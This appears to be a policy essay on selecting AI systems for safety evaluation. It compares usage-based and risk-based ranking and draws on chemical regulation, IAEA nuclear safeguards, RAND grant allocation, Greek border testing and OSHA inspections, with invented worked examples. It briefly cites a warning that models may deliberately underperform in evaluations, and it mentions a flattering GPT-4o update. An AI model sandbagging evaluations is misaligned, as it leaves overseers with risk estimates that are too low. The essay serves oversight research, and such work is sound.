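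Regulators had a good reason to accept these gaps. Companies know how much of a chemical they make before anyone has tested its toxicity. In the United States they already had to report every organic chemical they made or imported in amounts of at least 10,000 pounds a year, and the EPA's *The HPV Voluntary Challenge Chemical List* explains that the agency drew its list from those reports. An auditor can settle a dispute about tonnage with sales records, but a dispute about whether a chemical causes cancer can last for years, and settling it requires the data that the programme is trying to collect.

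A risk ranking made in 1989 would also have favoured substances that scientists had already studied. Known poisons would have come first, and substances with no data would have ranked low because there was no evidence against them. Choosing by tonnage made companies and governments examine large-volume chemicals that nobody had suspected.

### The American reform of 2016

In June 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The EPA must now sort existing chemicals into high and low priority and evaluate the risks of the high-priority ones. It considers a chemical's hazards and how people are exposed to it, including whether it persists in the environment, builds up in living things, affects vulnerable groups or is stored near drinking water. The EPA still considers volume, but only as one factor among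 several.

Under the Act, if the EPA lacks enough information to call a chemical low priority, it can allow more time to gather it. If the information is still insufficient, the EPA must designate the chemical high priority. A risk rule with this default doesn't reward a company for knowing little about its product.

The process is thorough but slow. Setting a chemical's priority takes nine to 12 months, and the evaluation can take another three years, or three and a half with an extension. The Act required the EPA to have at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way within three and a half years. At a rate of 20 chemicals every three years, the EPA would need about 420 years to evaluate the 2,800 chemicals on its 1998 list. It can do more than this minimum, but it can't evaluate nearly as many chemicals as the volume programme covered.

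The volume programme published basic data about chemicals without deciding whether they were safe. Under the 2016 Act, the EPA decides whether each chemical it evaluates presents an unreasonable risk, and it must regulate those that do. The older data probably made the new ranking easier, since the EPA can't compare the hazards of chemicals that nobody has tested.

### Inspecting declared nuclear material

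The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and other checks, called safeguards, to verify that countries don't use civil nuclear material to make weapons. It has safeguards agreements in force with 191 countries (IAEA, 2025). Most countries without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive agreement, which covers all of their nuclear material.

The basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium it is eight kilograms. Since the late 1980s, rules called the Safeguards Criteria have set how often inspectors visit each type of facility and how much they check, based on the quantity and type of material there. IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the time within which inspectors should detect the loss of a significant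 quantity:

| Material | Example | Time to detect a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Usable in a weapon, not irradiated | Separated plutonium | One month |
| Usable in a weapon, irradiated | Plutonium in spent fuel | Three months |
| Needs further enrichment or conversion in a reactor | Low-enriched uranium | One year |

The criteria therefore already took some account of the risk posed by the material, but not of the risk posed by the country. They were based on the assumption that any country might have the technical ability to turn stolen material into a weapon.

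Nuclear safeguards concentrated inspections in countries with large civil programmes. Inspectors visited a typical power reactor four times a year, which fits the three-month limit for detecting diversion of spent fuel. Suppose one country has 30 such reactors and no interest in weapons. Another has a secret enrichment plant and a single declared research reactor, also inspected four times a year. The first country gets 120 of the 124 inspections, or 97%. In the second, inspectors find all the declared material in place and have no reason to visit the secret plant.

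Japan, Germany and Canada have no nuclear weapons, but their large nuclear programmes required far more inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) than a country with one research reactor did. *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (Hibbs, 2012) quotes Herman Nackaerts, then the IAEA's head of safeguards, as saying that the agency had spent a great deal of energy on countries that showed no sign of wanting to cheat, while countries that did want to deceive it "were able to slip under our radar".

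The worst case was Iraq, where inspectors had been checking declared material and in 1991, after the Gulf War, discovered a large secret weapons programme. Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, argues in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that the Agency had always had the legal right to look for undeclared material but in practice had concentrated on declared facilities. Rockwood retells a joke by Hans Blix, the Agency's director at the time, about a man who searches for his key under a street lamp, although he isn't sure he lost it there, because it is easier to look where there is light.

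Countries with very little nuclear material could sign a small quantities protocol. Under the protocol's original text, the IAEA does not inspect these countries as part of the comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's governing board approved a stricter text in 2005, but some countries kept the old one. Twenty years later, the IAEA announced that it could no longer draw any conclusion about those countries. The exemption had saved work, but it had also left inspectors with too little evidence to tell whether it was justified.

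### Tailoring inspections to the country

In 1997 the Agency introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country provides more information and opens more places to inspectors. Hibbs counted 119 countries that had one by late 2012. If the Agency finds no diverted material and no sign of secret activity anywhere in such a country, it can reach what it calls the "broader conclusion", which it reviews every year.

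A country that gets this conclusion can expect fewer routine inspections. Spent fuel is useful for a weapon only after someone extracts its plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Rockwood explains that if the Agency is satisfied that a country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can reduce visits to a typical power reactor from four a year to one. In the example with 30 reactors, this would free 90 inspections a year.

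Since 2001 the Agency has also written a separate plan, which it calls a state-level approach, for each of a growing number of countries. Analysts first work out every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a weapon. For example, it might remove spent fuel from a declared reactor, extract the plutonium in a research reactor's shielded laboratory and turn it into metal at a hidden site.

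Inspectors then need a way to detect each step. They can check fuel records and count the fuel assemblies to detect a theft from the reactor. They can also visit the laboratory to look for unusual work, and search published information for signs of the hidden site. The Agency prioritizes steps the country has the skills to carry out and material that is nearly usable in a weapon. It assesses the country's capabilities, and its guidance excludes judgements about intent.

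Australia had the first such plan. By 2014 there were plans for 53 countries, and IAEA (2020) counts 131 at the end of 2019. Those 131 countries held 97% of the nuclear material (measured in significant quantities) in all countries with comprehensive agreements. The Agency reports that the plans have saved effort. It is much harder to know whether they make a secret programme easier to find, because a programme that inspectors miss doesn't appear in their statistics.

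### The objection that a risk rule discriminates

At a closed board meeting in June 2012, Russia objected that the state-level approach was discriminatory, and Switzerland asked for its criteria. Iran wanted the Agency to return to counting declared material. Argentina and Brazil, which had not signed an Additional Protocol, were apparently worried that the Agency would use the new approach to demand access they had never agreed to.

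Some of these objections may have been political. Russia had supported earlier reforms and, as a country with nuclear weapons, has no comprehensive agreement itself. Hibbs attributes its change of position mainly to a wider conflict with the West, and Iran had an obvious interest in less scrutiny. Switzerland's question was still fair. At a treaty meeting that April, a European country had suggested considering whether a state was a democracy when planning inspections. The idea was dropped, but it showed how a technical ranking could end up sorting states into friends and enemies.

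Some countries also distrusted the information behind the ranking. The Agency accepts intelligence from governments, and according to Hibbs, several countries were wary of such intelligence because the United States had misused it before the 2003 Iraq war. Officials from a few countries worried that the Agency would write the plans itself without negotiating them.

The Agency replied in 2014, after six technical meetings with its members. It limited itself to six factors:

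- the type of agreement a country has and the Agency's latest conclusion about it
- its nuclear facilities and technical skills
- the quality of its own system for tracking nuclear material
- whether inspectors can use particular methods there
- how it cooperates with the Agency
- the Agency's past experience there

It described these factors as objective and the list as complete, with no room for political considerations. It said it would consult each country, have a committee review every new plan and follow the same procedures for all countries with the same type of agreement. It also said the approach gave it no new legal rights and did not aim to "shift verification effort from one group of States to another".

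The reply was persuasive on several points. A closed list prevents officials from adding a country's form of government to it later, and assessing capability involves less guesswork than assessing intention. Any country with a comprehensive agreement can also earn lighter inspections by signing the protocol and satisfying the inspectors.

The promise about shifting effort is harder to accept. Hibbs describes the aim as doing inspections where they were most needed, which must mean that some countries get a larger share than before. Even if the number of inspections stayed the same in the riskier countries and fell elsewhere, the riskier countries' share would rise. Two of the six factors, cooperation and past experience, also leave room for judgement. The promise of equal treatment applies only within each type of agreement, so it doesn't help a country that resents how little inspection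 the nuclear powers accept.

The dispute took up at least two years of reports and meetings, but it didn't stop the reform. The number of countries with their own plans more than doubled over the next five years.

### When each rule worked

Ranking by quantity worked best when inspectors had reliable figures for quantity and almost no information about risk. Chemical regulators were in that position in 1989. An AI programme is not quite in the same position because, before release, it can only forecast how many users a system will have, whereas a chemical company can look up last year's tonnage. Training compute is more like tonnage because developers record it. User counts become more like tonnage after release, but the American chemicals list shows that old counts can be badly misleading.

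It also matters whether an oversight can be corrected later. If a regulator overlooks a harmful solvent for five years, people may fall ill, but it can still restrict the solvent and prevent further cases, so leaving small-volume chemicals until last was tolerable. If inspectors overlook a weapons programme for five years, a country may have a bomb, and no later inspection can undo that. Nuclear inspectors therefore couldn't rely on the amount of declared material, even though they could measure it very accurately. An AI model that could help someone make a pathogen is similar to the weapons programme, while a chatbot that gives slightly poor advice is more like the solvent.

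Inspectors who depend on consent also need a rule that the parties they inspect consider fair. REACH could impose its thresholds by law, but the IAEA needs a country's agreement before it can use the Additional Protocol, just as AISI needs a developer's. A threshold in tonnes or users is easy to defend because anyone can follow the calculation. The IAEA made its risk rule more acceptable by publishing the factors it used, leaving out countries' intentions, and offering lighter inspections to countries that were more open. The American framework for AI models, by contrast, keeps its threshold classified, so a company whose model is selected can't easily tell whether officials would have treated a rival's model the same way.

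## Combining use and risk in one selection

A programme can use both number of users and danger to rank systems. It can estimate the harm each system would cause in a year, from ordinary use and severe events together, and then estimate how much of that harm an evaluation would prevent.

### The value of one evaluation

If a system has U users and causes h cases of harm per user each year, its ordinary harm is Uh. If it has a probability p of enabling or causing a severe event in a given year, and the event would harm L people, its expected severe harm is pL. The total is Uh + pL.

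An evaluation would avert only a share of this harm, q. It also uses capacity, so the programme should divide the harm averted by the evaluation's cost, c, which it can measure in person-weeks. The value of evaluating a system is then:

q(Uh + pL) / c

Suppose a chatbot has 50 million users and harms two in every million of them each year, or 100 people. It also has a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an event that would harm a million people, which adds an expected 100. If an evaluation prevents a quarter of the total and takes ten person-weeks, it prevents an expected 50 cases of harm, or five per person-week.

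Ranking by number of users gives the same order as this formula if p is zero and h, q and c are the same for every system. Ranking by p gives the same order if ordinary harm is negligible and L, q and c are the same for every system. Neither set of conditions holds for AI systems in general, but either may be close enough to true for a programme that tests only one kind of product.

Adding Uh to pL requires a common unit, so somebody has to decide how many pieces of bad medical advice are as serious as one death. Willis, Morral and colleagues faced the same problem in *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), a RAND study of how American cities should share counter-terrorism money. They treat the weighting of deaths, injuries and property losses as a value judgement that officials should make openly. The formula also treats a 0.1% chance of a million victims as equal to a thousand certain victims.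 A programme that considers the catastrophe worse can use a higher L.

Companies weigh similar considerations when they launch products. *From More to Better* (2026), a paper on digital experiments, argues that whether a coding agent's weakness should block a launch depends on how often users encounter it and how serious the consequences are. A rare but damaging failure might stop a launch even if average quality has improved.

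### Tests that can't change a decision

The share q is the product of the chance that the evaluation finds the fault, the chance that the finding changes what the developer does, and the share of the harm that the change removes. If these are 60%, 50% and 80%, q is 24%. If the developer will release the system unchanged regardless of the result, q is zero, and the evaluation averts no harm even if the system has a billion users. For example, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI released it anyway.

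Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, derive the same result for a company that monitors its own AI product. If the company can't adjust its repairs to what an evaluation reveals, the evaluation has no value and the money spent on it is lost. They studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 of its interviews and produced findings roughly every two weeks, but the company changed the live version only three times. The change log contains no references to evaluation findings, although engineers may have used the findings without recording it.

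Reviewers also scored a test version of the agent. Their average rating fell from 8.5 out of ten to 3.9, and the faulty version never reached applicants. Zhang and Esposito couldn't establish whether the reviewers' scores or the engineers' own checks stopped its release. Either way, someone could still act on the finding, which is the main advantage of testing before release.

A finding also has no value for a decision that everyone would make without it. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos from the public when AISI published its results, so the results couldn't have caused that decision. They may still have been useful, since *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists other benefits of evaluations, such as better testing methods and early warning for governments. A programme could add these benefits to the formula, but they would be hard to quantify.

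Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, recommend identifying the decision that depends on an evaluation before designing it. They also want experts to agree in advance on which result would count as dangerous, because disputes are more damaging once the results are in. A programme could ask developers which result would make them delay the release. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) stresses that the results also have to arrive in time. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, q falls to almost zero.

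Ranking by q, however, rewards developers that never change their plans. Such a developer lowers q for all its systems, so a programme that applied the formula strictly would stop testing them. To avoid this, the programme should also count decisions that other people might make. If the programme can publish a bad result, hospitals may refuse to buy the product, and a government may ban it from government offices.

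The staff time an evaluation takes can change the ranking just as much. Suppose a light test for emotional dependence takes three person-weeks and would avert half of 800 cases of harm, which is about 133 cases per person-week. An elevated biology evaluation takes 36 person-weeks and would avert half of 1,200 expected cases, or about 17 per person-week. The programme would start with the emotional dependence test, although it addresses fewer cases.

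RAND makes the same point with New York and Des Moines. Even if New York faces more terrorism risk, money could do more good in Des Moines if protection is more cost-effective there. Nobody had the data to tell whether it was, so Willis and colleagues recommended dividing the money according to risk until someone did, reasoning that places with more risk probably have more opportunities to reduce it. AI evaluators can count person-weeks but have hardly any data on q, so it is reasonable to start by treating q and c as equal and adjust them where there is a clear reason.

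### Eight systems and three evaluations

Suppose a programme has time to evaluate three of the eight systems on its list. All the numbers in this example are invented. A severe event would harm a million people, and q and c are the same for every system.

| System | Users (millions) | Ordinary harm per million users | Ordinary harm, Uh | Yearly chance of severe event, p | Severe harm, pL | Total |
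|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted cyber model | about 0 | – | 0 | 0.2% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flagship chatbot | 300 | 2 | 600 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Open-weight model | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.15% | 1,500 | 1,510 |
| Biological tool | about 0 | – | 0 | 0.12% | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Small default model | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Companion app | 20 | 40 | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Search summaries | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
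| Office assistant | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The total is 8,460 cases a year. The three systems with the most users (the search summaries, the small default model and the flagship chatbot) account for 2,900 cases, or 34%. The three with the highest p (the cyber model, the open-weight model and the biological tool) account for 56%. Ranking by the sum replaces the biological tool with the flagship chatbot, which raises the share to 60%.

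The usage rule does badly partly because it leaves out h. The search summaries have 50 times as many users as the companion app but cause less than half as much harm. Ranking by Uh instead of U would replace the search summaries with the companion app and cover 40%.

The sum does only slightly better than p alone, because severe events account for two-thirds of the harm in this example. This result depends entirely on the estimates of p, which are the least reliable numbers in the table.

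### When the probabilities are wrong

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to estimate p. Experts break an attack into steps, estimate the chance of success at each step, and multiply. If an attack has five steps and each succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24%

If the true figure for each step is 20%, the figure for the whole attack is 0.03%, and if it is 45%, the figure for the whole attack is 1.8%. Experts could easily disagree by that much about a single step, and the resulting estimates for the whole attack would differ by a factor of more than 50. The programme also needs to know how many people will try, which is probably even harder to estimate.

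Errors in p are unlikely to cancel out across systems. The same paper warns that if evaluators fail to draw out what models can do, or if models deliberately underperform, every risk estimate based on those evaluations will be too low. Experts who overestimate attackers' skills would make all the estimates too high.

Suppose the programme applies the sum to the original estimates to choose its three systems, and every true p turns out to be a tenth of its estimate. The total harm is then 3,330 cases. The three systems with the most users cover 60% of it, and the three with the highest p cover 14%. The three the programme chose cover 32%, while the best three would have covered 75%.

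The programme could protect itself with quotas, reserving one place for the system with the highest p, one for the system with the most ordinary harm and one for the system with the highest sum among the rest. These places would go to the cyber model, the small default model and the flagship chatbot, respectively. The table shows how much of the harm each choice covers, including when every p is ten times its estimate.

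| How the programme chooses | Estimates of p correct | True p a tenth as high | True p ten times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users | 34% | 60% | 20% |
| Highest p | 56% | 14% | 79% |
| Highest sum | 60% | 32% | 76% |
| One reserved place of each kind | 54% | 57% | 53% |

### The argument over quotas

Quotas lead a programme to evaluate some systems that are expected to cause less harm than others it leaves out. If the estimates are correct, the programme has evaluated a default model with 1,000 expected cases instead of an open-weight model with 1,510. The loss may be larger than that difference, because a developer can fix its default model after release but can't recall an open-weight one. If the developer would have found the default model's fault within three months anyway, evaluating the model before release prevents at most a quarter of the year's harm, or 250 cases.

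Quotas can also last long after people have forgotten the reason for them. According to RAND, an American homeland security grant programme initially gave each state 0.75% of the money and divided the rest by population. The 50 equal shares made up 37.5% of the money, and Wyoming's share of that portion was as large as New York's.

The reply is that nobody knows p well enough to rely on the sum. Quotas cover between 53% and 57% of the harm in all three cases, while the sum covers anywhere from 32% to 76%. Manski (2008) gives this reply a theoretical basis in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*. He measures how far each policy falls short of the best one in each possible state of the world, and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. When it is unclear which of two policies is better, this method mixes them, unless there are large fixed costs or moral reasons against dividing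 people between them.

If the estimates in the eight-system example are either correct or ten times too high, the three systems chosen by the quotas fall short of the best possible choice by at most 600 cases. No other set of three has a smaller maximum shortfall, and the maximum for the set chosen by the sum is 1,440 cases.

That result depends on leaving out the scenario in which p is ten times higher than estimated. In that scenario the total harm is almost 60,000 cases, and the quotas fall 15,410 short of the best choice, while the sum falls only 1,400 short. Quotas are safer for covering a steady share of the harm, but not for limiting the number of people harmed in the worst case. If a programme's staff suspect that its light tests understate what models can do, they should therefore keep the share reserved for ordinary harm fairly small.

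A single score can also account for the uncertainty in p. If the original estimates of p and estimates a tenth as high are equally likely to be right, the average p is 55% of the original. The flagship chatbot then has 1,150 expected cases, the cyber model 1,100 and the default model 1,000. These are the same systems that the quotas selected. Quotas are therefore most useful when the people running a programme can't agree on how likely each error is, or don't trust themselves to keep adjusting the score honestly.

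RAND's simulations offer encouraging evidence for using a single score. Willis and colleagues combined three views of the terrorist threat into one risk estimate for each of 47 urban areas. They then ran 5,000 random trials at each level of error, letting each area's true risk differ from the underlying model by a factor of up to 100. The combined estimate underestimated cities' shares of risk less than simpler measures did. Population alone performed little better than random choice, but population multiplied by population density performed almost as well as the combined estimate.

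The combined estimate had an advantage because it came from the same model as the simulated risks. In another simulation, based on population density, the combined estimate's average error was similar to the density measure's once the assumed errors were large, but its worst results were poorer. Another difference matters more for AI: the cities' errors varied independently, and an error common to all of them wouldn't have changed their shares. In the AI example, a common error in p changes the ranking because it affects severe harm but not ordinary harm.

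The size of each quota is largely a matter of judgement. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, an online summary of investment research, reports that an even split is approximately the safest when all the options are highly and about equally uncertain. AI programmes don't quite meet that condition, since developers can measure much ordinary harm after a release, while p may remain a guess for years. Manski's exception for fixed costs also applies, because an institute that employs only weapons and cyber specialists would have to hire a new team before it could use a place reserved for companion apps.

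### Minimum thresholds on either measure

A programme could instead evaluate every system that exceeds a threshold for either ordinary harm or p. Vanschoren's two-part trigger has a similar form, though both parts concern the model's capabilities and tendencies. Mougan and colleagues include a model's number of potential users in their list of early signs of risk. A developer can check such signs itself, so it knows in advance whether to expect an evaluation.

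Thresholds are less useful for filling a fixed number of places. With limits of 1,000 cases of ordinary harm or a p of 0.15%, the cyber model, the open-weight model and the default model qualify. They cover 53% of the harm in the original example, about as much as the quotas do. But the flagship chatbot, which has the second-highest total, is below both limits. Lowering them to 500 cases and 0.1% would include it, but then six systems would qualify for three evaluations.

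The number of systems that qualify can also change suddenly. If the programme cut all its estimates of p to a tenth, only the default model would remain above the original limits, leaving two places empty. Thresholds are therefore better suited to a law that requires developers to do the testing than to an institute with a fixed staff. An institute can still use them to decide which systems get a light test.

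### Light tests for many and deep tests for few

With AISI's three depths of testing, a programme can use the results of short tests to decide which systems to test in more depth. Three standard evaluations take the ten-person team 30 person-weeks. Light tests of all eight systems would take 24 of those, leaving too little time for even one standard evaluation. Giving all eight the one-day screening test described earlier would take 1.6 person-weeks, which is easier to justify.

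Screening helps only if it changes the programme's choice. Suppose the original estimates of p are equally likely to be right or ten times too high, and a perfect screening test would show which. Without screening, the best three systems account for an average of 3,250 cases. With screening, the programme can choose systems that account for 5,110 cases if the estimates are right or 2,500 if they are too high. The average is then 3,805 cases, 17% more than without screening.

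A real screening test would improve it less, since p depends on more than what the model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends focusing on the uncertain number that would most change the overall estimate. In the example, that means screening the open-weight model and the biological tool, which are just above and below the cut-off. The search summaries would have to be more than five times as harmful as estimated to reach the top three, so testing them first would probably not change the selection.

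Screening also doesn't settle how to weigh the two kinds of harm, so a programme still needs a score or quotas for the deeper evaluations. The ten-person team has time for 30 light evaluations, eight standard ones and one elevated one a year. It could choose the 30 by setting low thresholds for expected users and capabilities. After the light tests, it could give three standard evaluations to the systems with the highest p, two to those with the greatest ordinary harm and three to those with the highest sums among the rest. The elevated evaluation would go to the system with the most worrying results.

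This division favours severe events, which seems right for a government institute with access to classified information. A consumer protection agency might reasonably reverse the numbers. Whatever division a programme chooses, it would do well to leave a reserved place empty when no system on the list is suitable. Otherwise it might spend ten person-weeks evaluating the office assistant just to fill a place.

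### Dividing the work between evaluators

So far the formula has used a single q for each system, but few evaluations can reduce both kinds of harm. It is more accurate to give each kind its own share:

(q₁Uh + q₂pL) / c

For a team of cyber and weapons specialists, q₁ is close to zero, so the flagship chatbot counts for 1,000 cases instead of 1,600 and ranks below the biological tool, which counts for 1,200. Adding the two kinds of harm loses most of its benefit if the programme can test for only one of them.

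Two teams with different skills can cover much more harm if each ranks the systems by the kind of harm it specialises in. Suppose one team specialises in severe events and the other in ordinary harm, and each can do three evaluations. If both test the three systems with the highest sums, the severe-event team covers 4,500 cases, but the other team adds only 610 because the cyber model has almost no users and the open-weight model has few. Together they cover 60% of the harm. If each team uses its own ranking, the severe-event team tests the cyber model, the open-weight model and the biological tool, while the other team tests the default model, the companion app and the flagship chatbot. Together they then cover 84%.

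The AI Security Institute (AISI) has partly followed this logic. In 2024 it wrote that it concentrated on areas where government had particular expertise, such as national security, and where it wouldn't duplicate others' work. This approach makes sense only if someone else covers the remaining areas.

Developers are the obvious candidates to test for much of the ordinary harm, but their teams have limits. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that about a billion people use these systems in dozens of languages. A company's testers probably aren't fluent in all of them. An evaluator in Jakarta or Nairobi may therefore have a higher q for some faults than a better-funded team in San Francisco.

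Evaluators can also specialise in a stage of the work. Members of the Frontier Model Forum first assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities and then whether their safeguards are good enough, and the forum sees a role for outsiders in both stages. A biologist might be best at the first and a jailbreaking specialist at the second. Singapore's AI safety institute has written about testing finished systems in the setting where people use them, drawing on a December 2025 meeting of an international network of evaluators. The network stressed that tests should reflect real users and a system's actual purpose. Testing a writing assistant in the hospital that adopts it to sort emergency patients would reveal more than another general test of the model.

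OpenAI says it works to support a diverse group of qualified assessors who can regularly test its frontier models. This gives it access to several kinds of expertise, but it also lets the developer decide which questions outsiders can ask. If it invites four cyber teams and nobody who studies emotional dependence, it still has a gap in expertise despite the number of evaluators. If developers agreed to share the information, evaluators could reduce this problem by keeping a shared record of which risks each system has been tested for, as European ports do with their inspection database.

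Evaluating the same model twice is sometimes worthwhile. If an evaluation averts half of the cyber model's expected harm, 1,000 cases remain, and an equally good second evaluation would avert another 500. A first evaluation of the open-weight model would avert about 750, so it should come before a second evaluation of the cyber model. But if the cyber model's first evaluator had only four days, or depends on the developer's goodwill, its result is less reliable and more harm probably remains. An independent second evaluation could then be a better use of time.

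## Random checks on what the rule misses

Quotas, scores and thresholds all leave most systems untested, and a programme that never tests any of those systems can't tell how good its ranking is. Suppose it evaluates the top 20 of 200 systems and finds serious problems in eight. It would get the same result whether none of the other 180 systems had serious problems or 72 of them did. In the first case, the ranking worked very well. In the second, the rate is 40% in both groups, so the ranking did no better than random selection.

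A programme can learn more by spending part of its capacity, the *random share*, on systems chosen at random, whatever their rank. American customs officers examine some cargo at random for the same reason. It is most useful to choose from the systems that the main rule did not select.

### What a run of clean results can show

If a share p of the low-ranked systems have a serious problem, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 20 clean checks:

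(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

Statisticians often use the shortcut 3/n, which gives 15% here and gets more accurate as n grows. The table uses the exact formula, with three person-weeks for a light test and ten for a standard evaluation.

| Random checks, all clean | Share that could still have a serious problem | Person-weeks as light tests | Person-weeks as standard evaluations |
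|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 9 | 30 |
| 8 | 31% | 24 | 80 |
| 20 | 14% | 60 | 200 |
| 60 | 5% | 180 | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 900 | 3,000 |

If the ten-person team from earlier used all eight of its standard evaluations in a year on low-ranked systems picked by lottery and found none dangerous, nearly a third of all low-ranked systems could still be dangerous. Light tests are more realistic. Ten a year would take 30 person-weeks, or 14% of the team's capacity, and the team would have its 20 results after two years.

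By then, developers would have replaced many of the systems tested in the first year. Light tests also miss some problems. If they catch only 80% of serious ones, the share of systems with a serious problem could still be as high as 17% after 20 clean results, rather than 14%. Programmes could get enough results sooner by pooling them. If four institutes each drew five systems from a shared list, they would have 20 results in a year.

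Random checks are nearly useless for measuring very rare dangers. If one in 1,000 low-ranked systems could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators would need to check about 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding one. Random checks can reveal that a ranking is badly wrong, but a programme of this size can't use them to show that the lowest-ranked systems are safe.

Finding a dangerous system in a random check is more informative than finding none. If only one low-ranked system in 1,000 were dangerous, the chance of finding any in a random sample of 20 would be about 2%. Evaluators who had assumed a rate that low should start revising their ranking after a single discovery.

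### How Greece divided its border tests

Greece faced a similar choice in the summer of 2020, when it reopened to tourists but could test only a fraction of them for Covid-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, a system that chose which arrivals to test at all 40 points of entry from August to November. Eva used reinforcement learning, which means that it used the results of its earlier choices to make later ones.

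Every household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its country and region of origin and the age and gender of one member. Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country, with separate types for regions that looked riskier than the rest of their country. Each day it estimated each type's infection rate from the past two weeks of test results. Only about two travellers in 1,000 were infected, and few visitors came from some countries, so when a type had little data, Eva partly used results from similar countries.

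It then gave each type a score that rose with the estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of that estimate. A country with 40 recent tests, all negative, could still have an infection rate of 7%, by the formula above. Eva assigned a test to the type with the highest score, lowered that type's uncertainty as if the result had already arrived, and repeated this until the day's tests ran out. Without this adjustment, it would have kept choosing the same type all day, because laboratories took up to 48 hours to return results. It picked travellers at random within each type.

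The designers tuned the system so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days, roughly enough to tell an infection rate of 0.5% from one of 0.1%. If Eva had tested only the types with the highest known rates, it would soon have lacked recent data on the others, and an outbreak among them could have gone unnoticed.

After a surge in August, about 40% of tests went to travellers who would not have been tested if the system had chosen only those with the highest estimated infection rates. Most of these travellers came from medium-risk groups, and the average estimated infection rate among everyone tested was only about 20% lower than it would have been otherwise.

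Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers in the peak season as random testing would have. In October, with fewer arrivals, Greece could test 31% of travellers instead of 18%, and the ratio fell to 1.36. Targeting helps most when tests are scarce, as AI evaluations are.

Eva also found 25% to 45% more infections in the peak season than Greece would have found by allocating tests according to each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Those figures were almost useless for identifying which countries' travellers were risky.

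These comparisons are estimates by the system's developers, though *Nature* published the work after review, according to Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021). To estimate what random testing would have found, the developers reweighted Eva's results. If Eva tested 40% of arrivals from a country and random testing would have tested 20%, ten infections found there count as five. The method works only for groups that Eva tested at least occasionally. A programme that never tests low-ranked systems therefore can't calculate afterwards how another rule would have done.

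An AI programme can't update its estimates daily as Eva did with about 5,300 tests a day, but it can still test more where it is uncertain. In its lottery of low-ranked systems, it could give higher odds to new kinds of tools and to systems from developers it has never tested, as long as it records the odds.

### What American workplace inspectors learned

Random selection can also show whether inspections work. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect fewer than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. In one programme, OSHA targeted dangerous workplaces and assigned some of the inspections at random.

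If OSHA visits a factory after an unusually bad year, the factory would probably have had fewer injuries the next year even without the visit. The lottery removed this problem because chance decided which eligible workplaces got a visit. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that an inspection led to an average of 2.4 fewer serious injuries (9%) over the next five years.

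They then used machine learning to estimate what other targeting rules would have achieved. OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. Over the decade they studied, the better rules could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers, with social benefits of almost $1 billion.

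OSHA tends to rely on past injury records, which depend on what employers report and may no longer describe current conditions. According to an article from the Center for Progressive Reform, targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and misses firms whose rates are low because their reporting is inaccurate or because their hazards haven't yet hurt anyone.

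Ranking American workplaces by expected injuries did almost as well as ranking them by injuries averted. This is encouraging for AI programmes, because evaluators have hardly any data on how much harm an evaluation prevents (q in the earlier formula). But Johnson and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of workplaces, far more than any AI programme has on models. The OSHA lottery also seems to have covered only workplaces already considered dangerous, so it provides little evidence about those that never made the list.

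### How often to return to the riskiest systems

Models change after release, so a programme may want to retest them, and it has to decide how much more often to retest the risky ones. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) studied a version of this problem at security checkpoints, where officials were considering extra screening by ethnicity or nationality.

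The calculation assumes that one person in a population of N is a wrongdoer, and that the guards know each person's probability pᵢ of being that wrongdoer. They pick people for screening with chances qᵢ, which they can set as they like, but they don't remember whom they have already cleared. If the wrongdoer is person i, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average. Across all the possibilities, the average is:

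Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

If the guards choose everyone equally often, each qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If they choose people in proportion to risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, every term is 1 and the sum is again N. This profiling does no better than choosing everyone equally often because the guards keep rechecking the same innocent people. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ, where it equals (Σ √pᵢ)².

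Take 1,000 travellers, ten of whom are each 100 times as likely as any of the others to be the wrongdoer.

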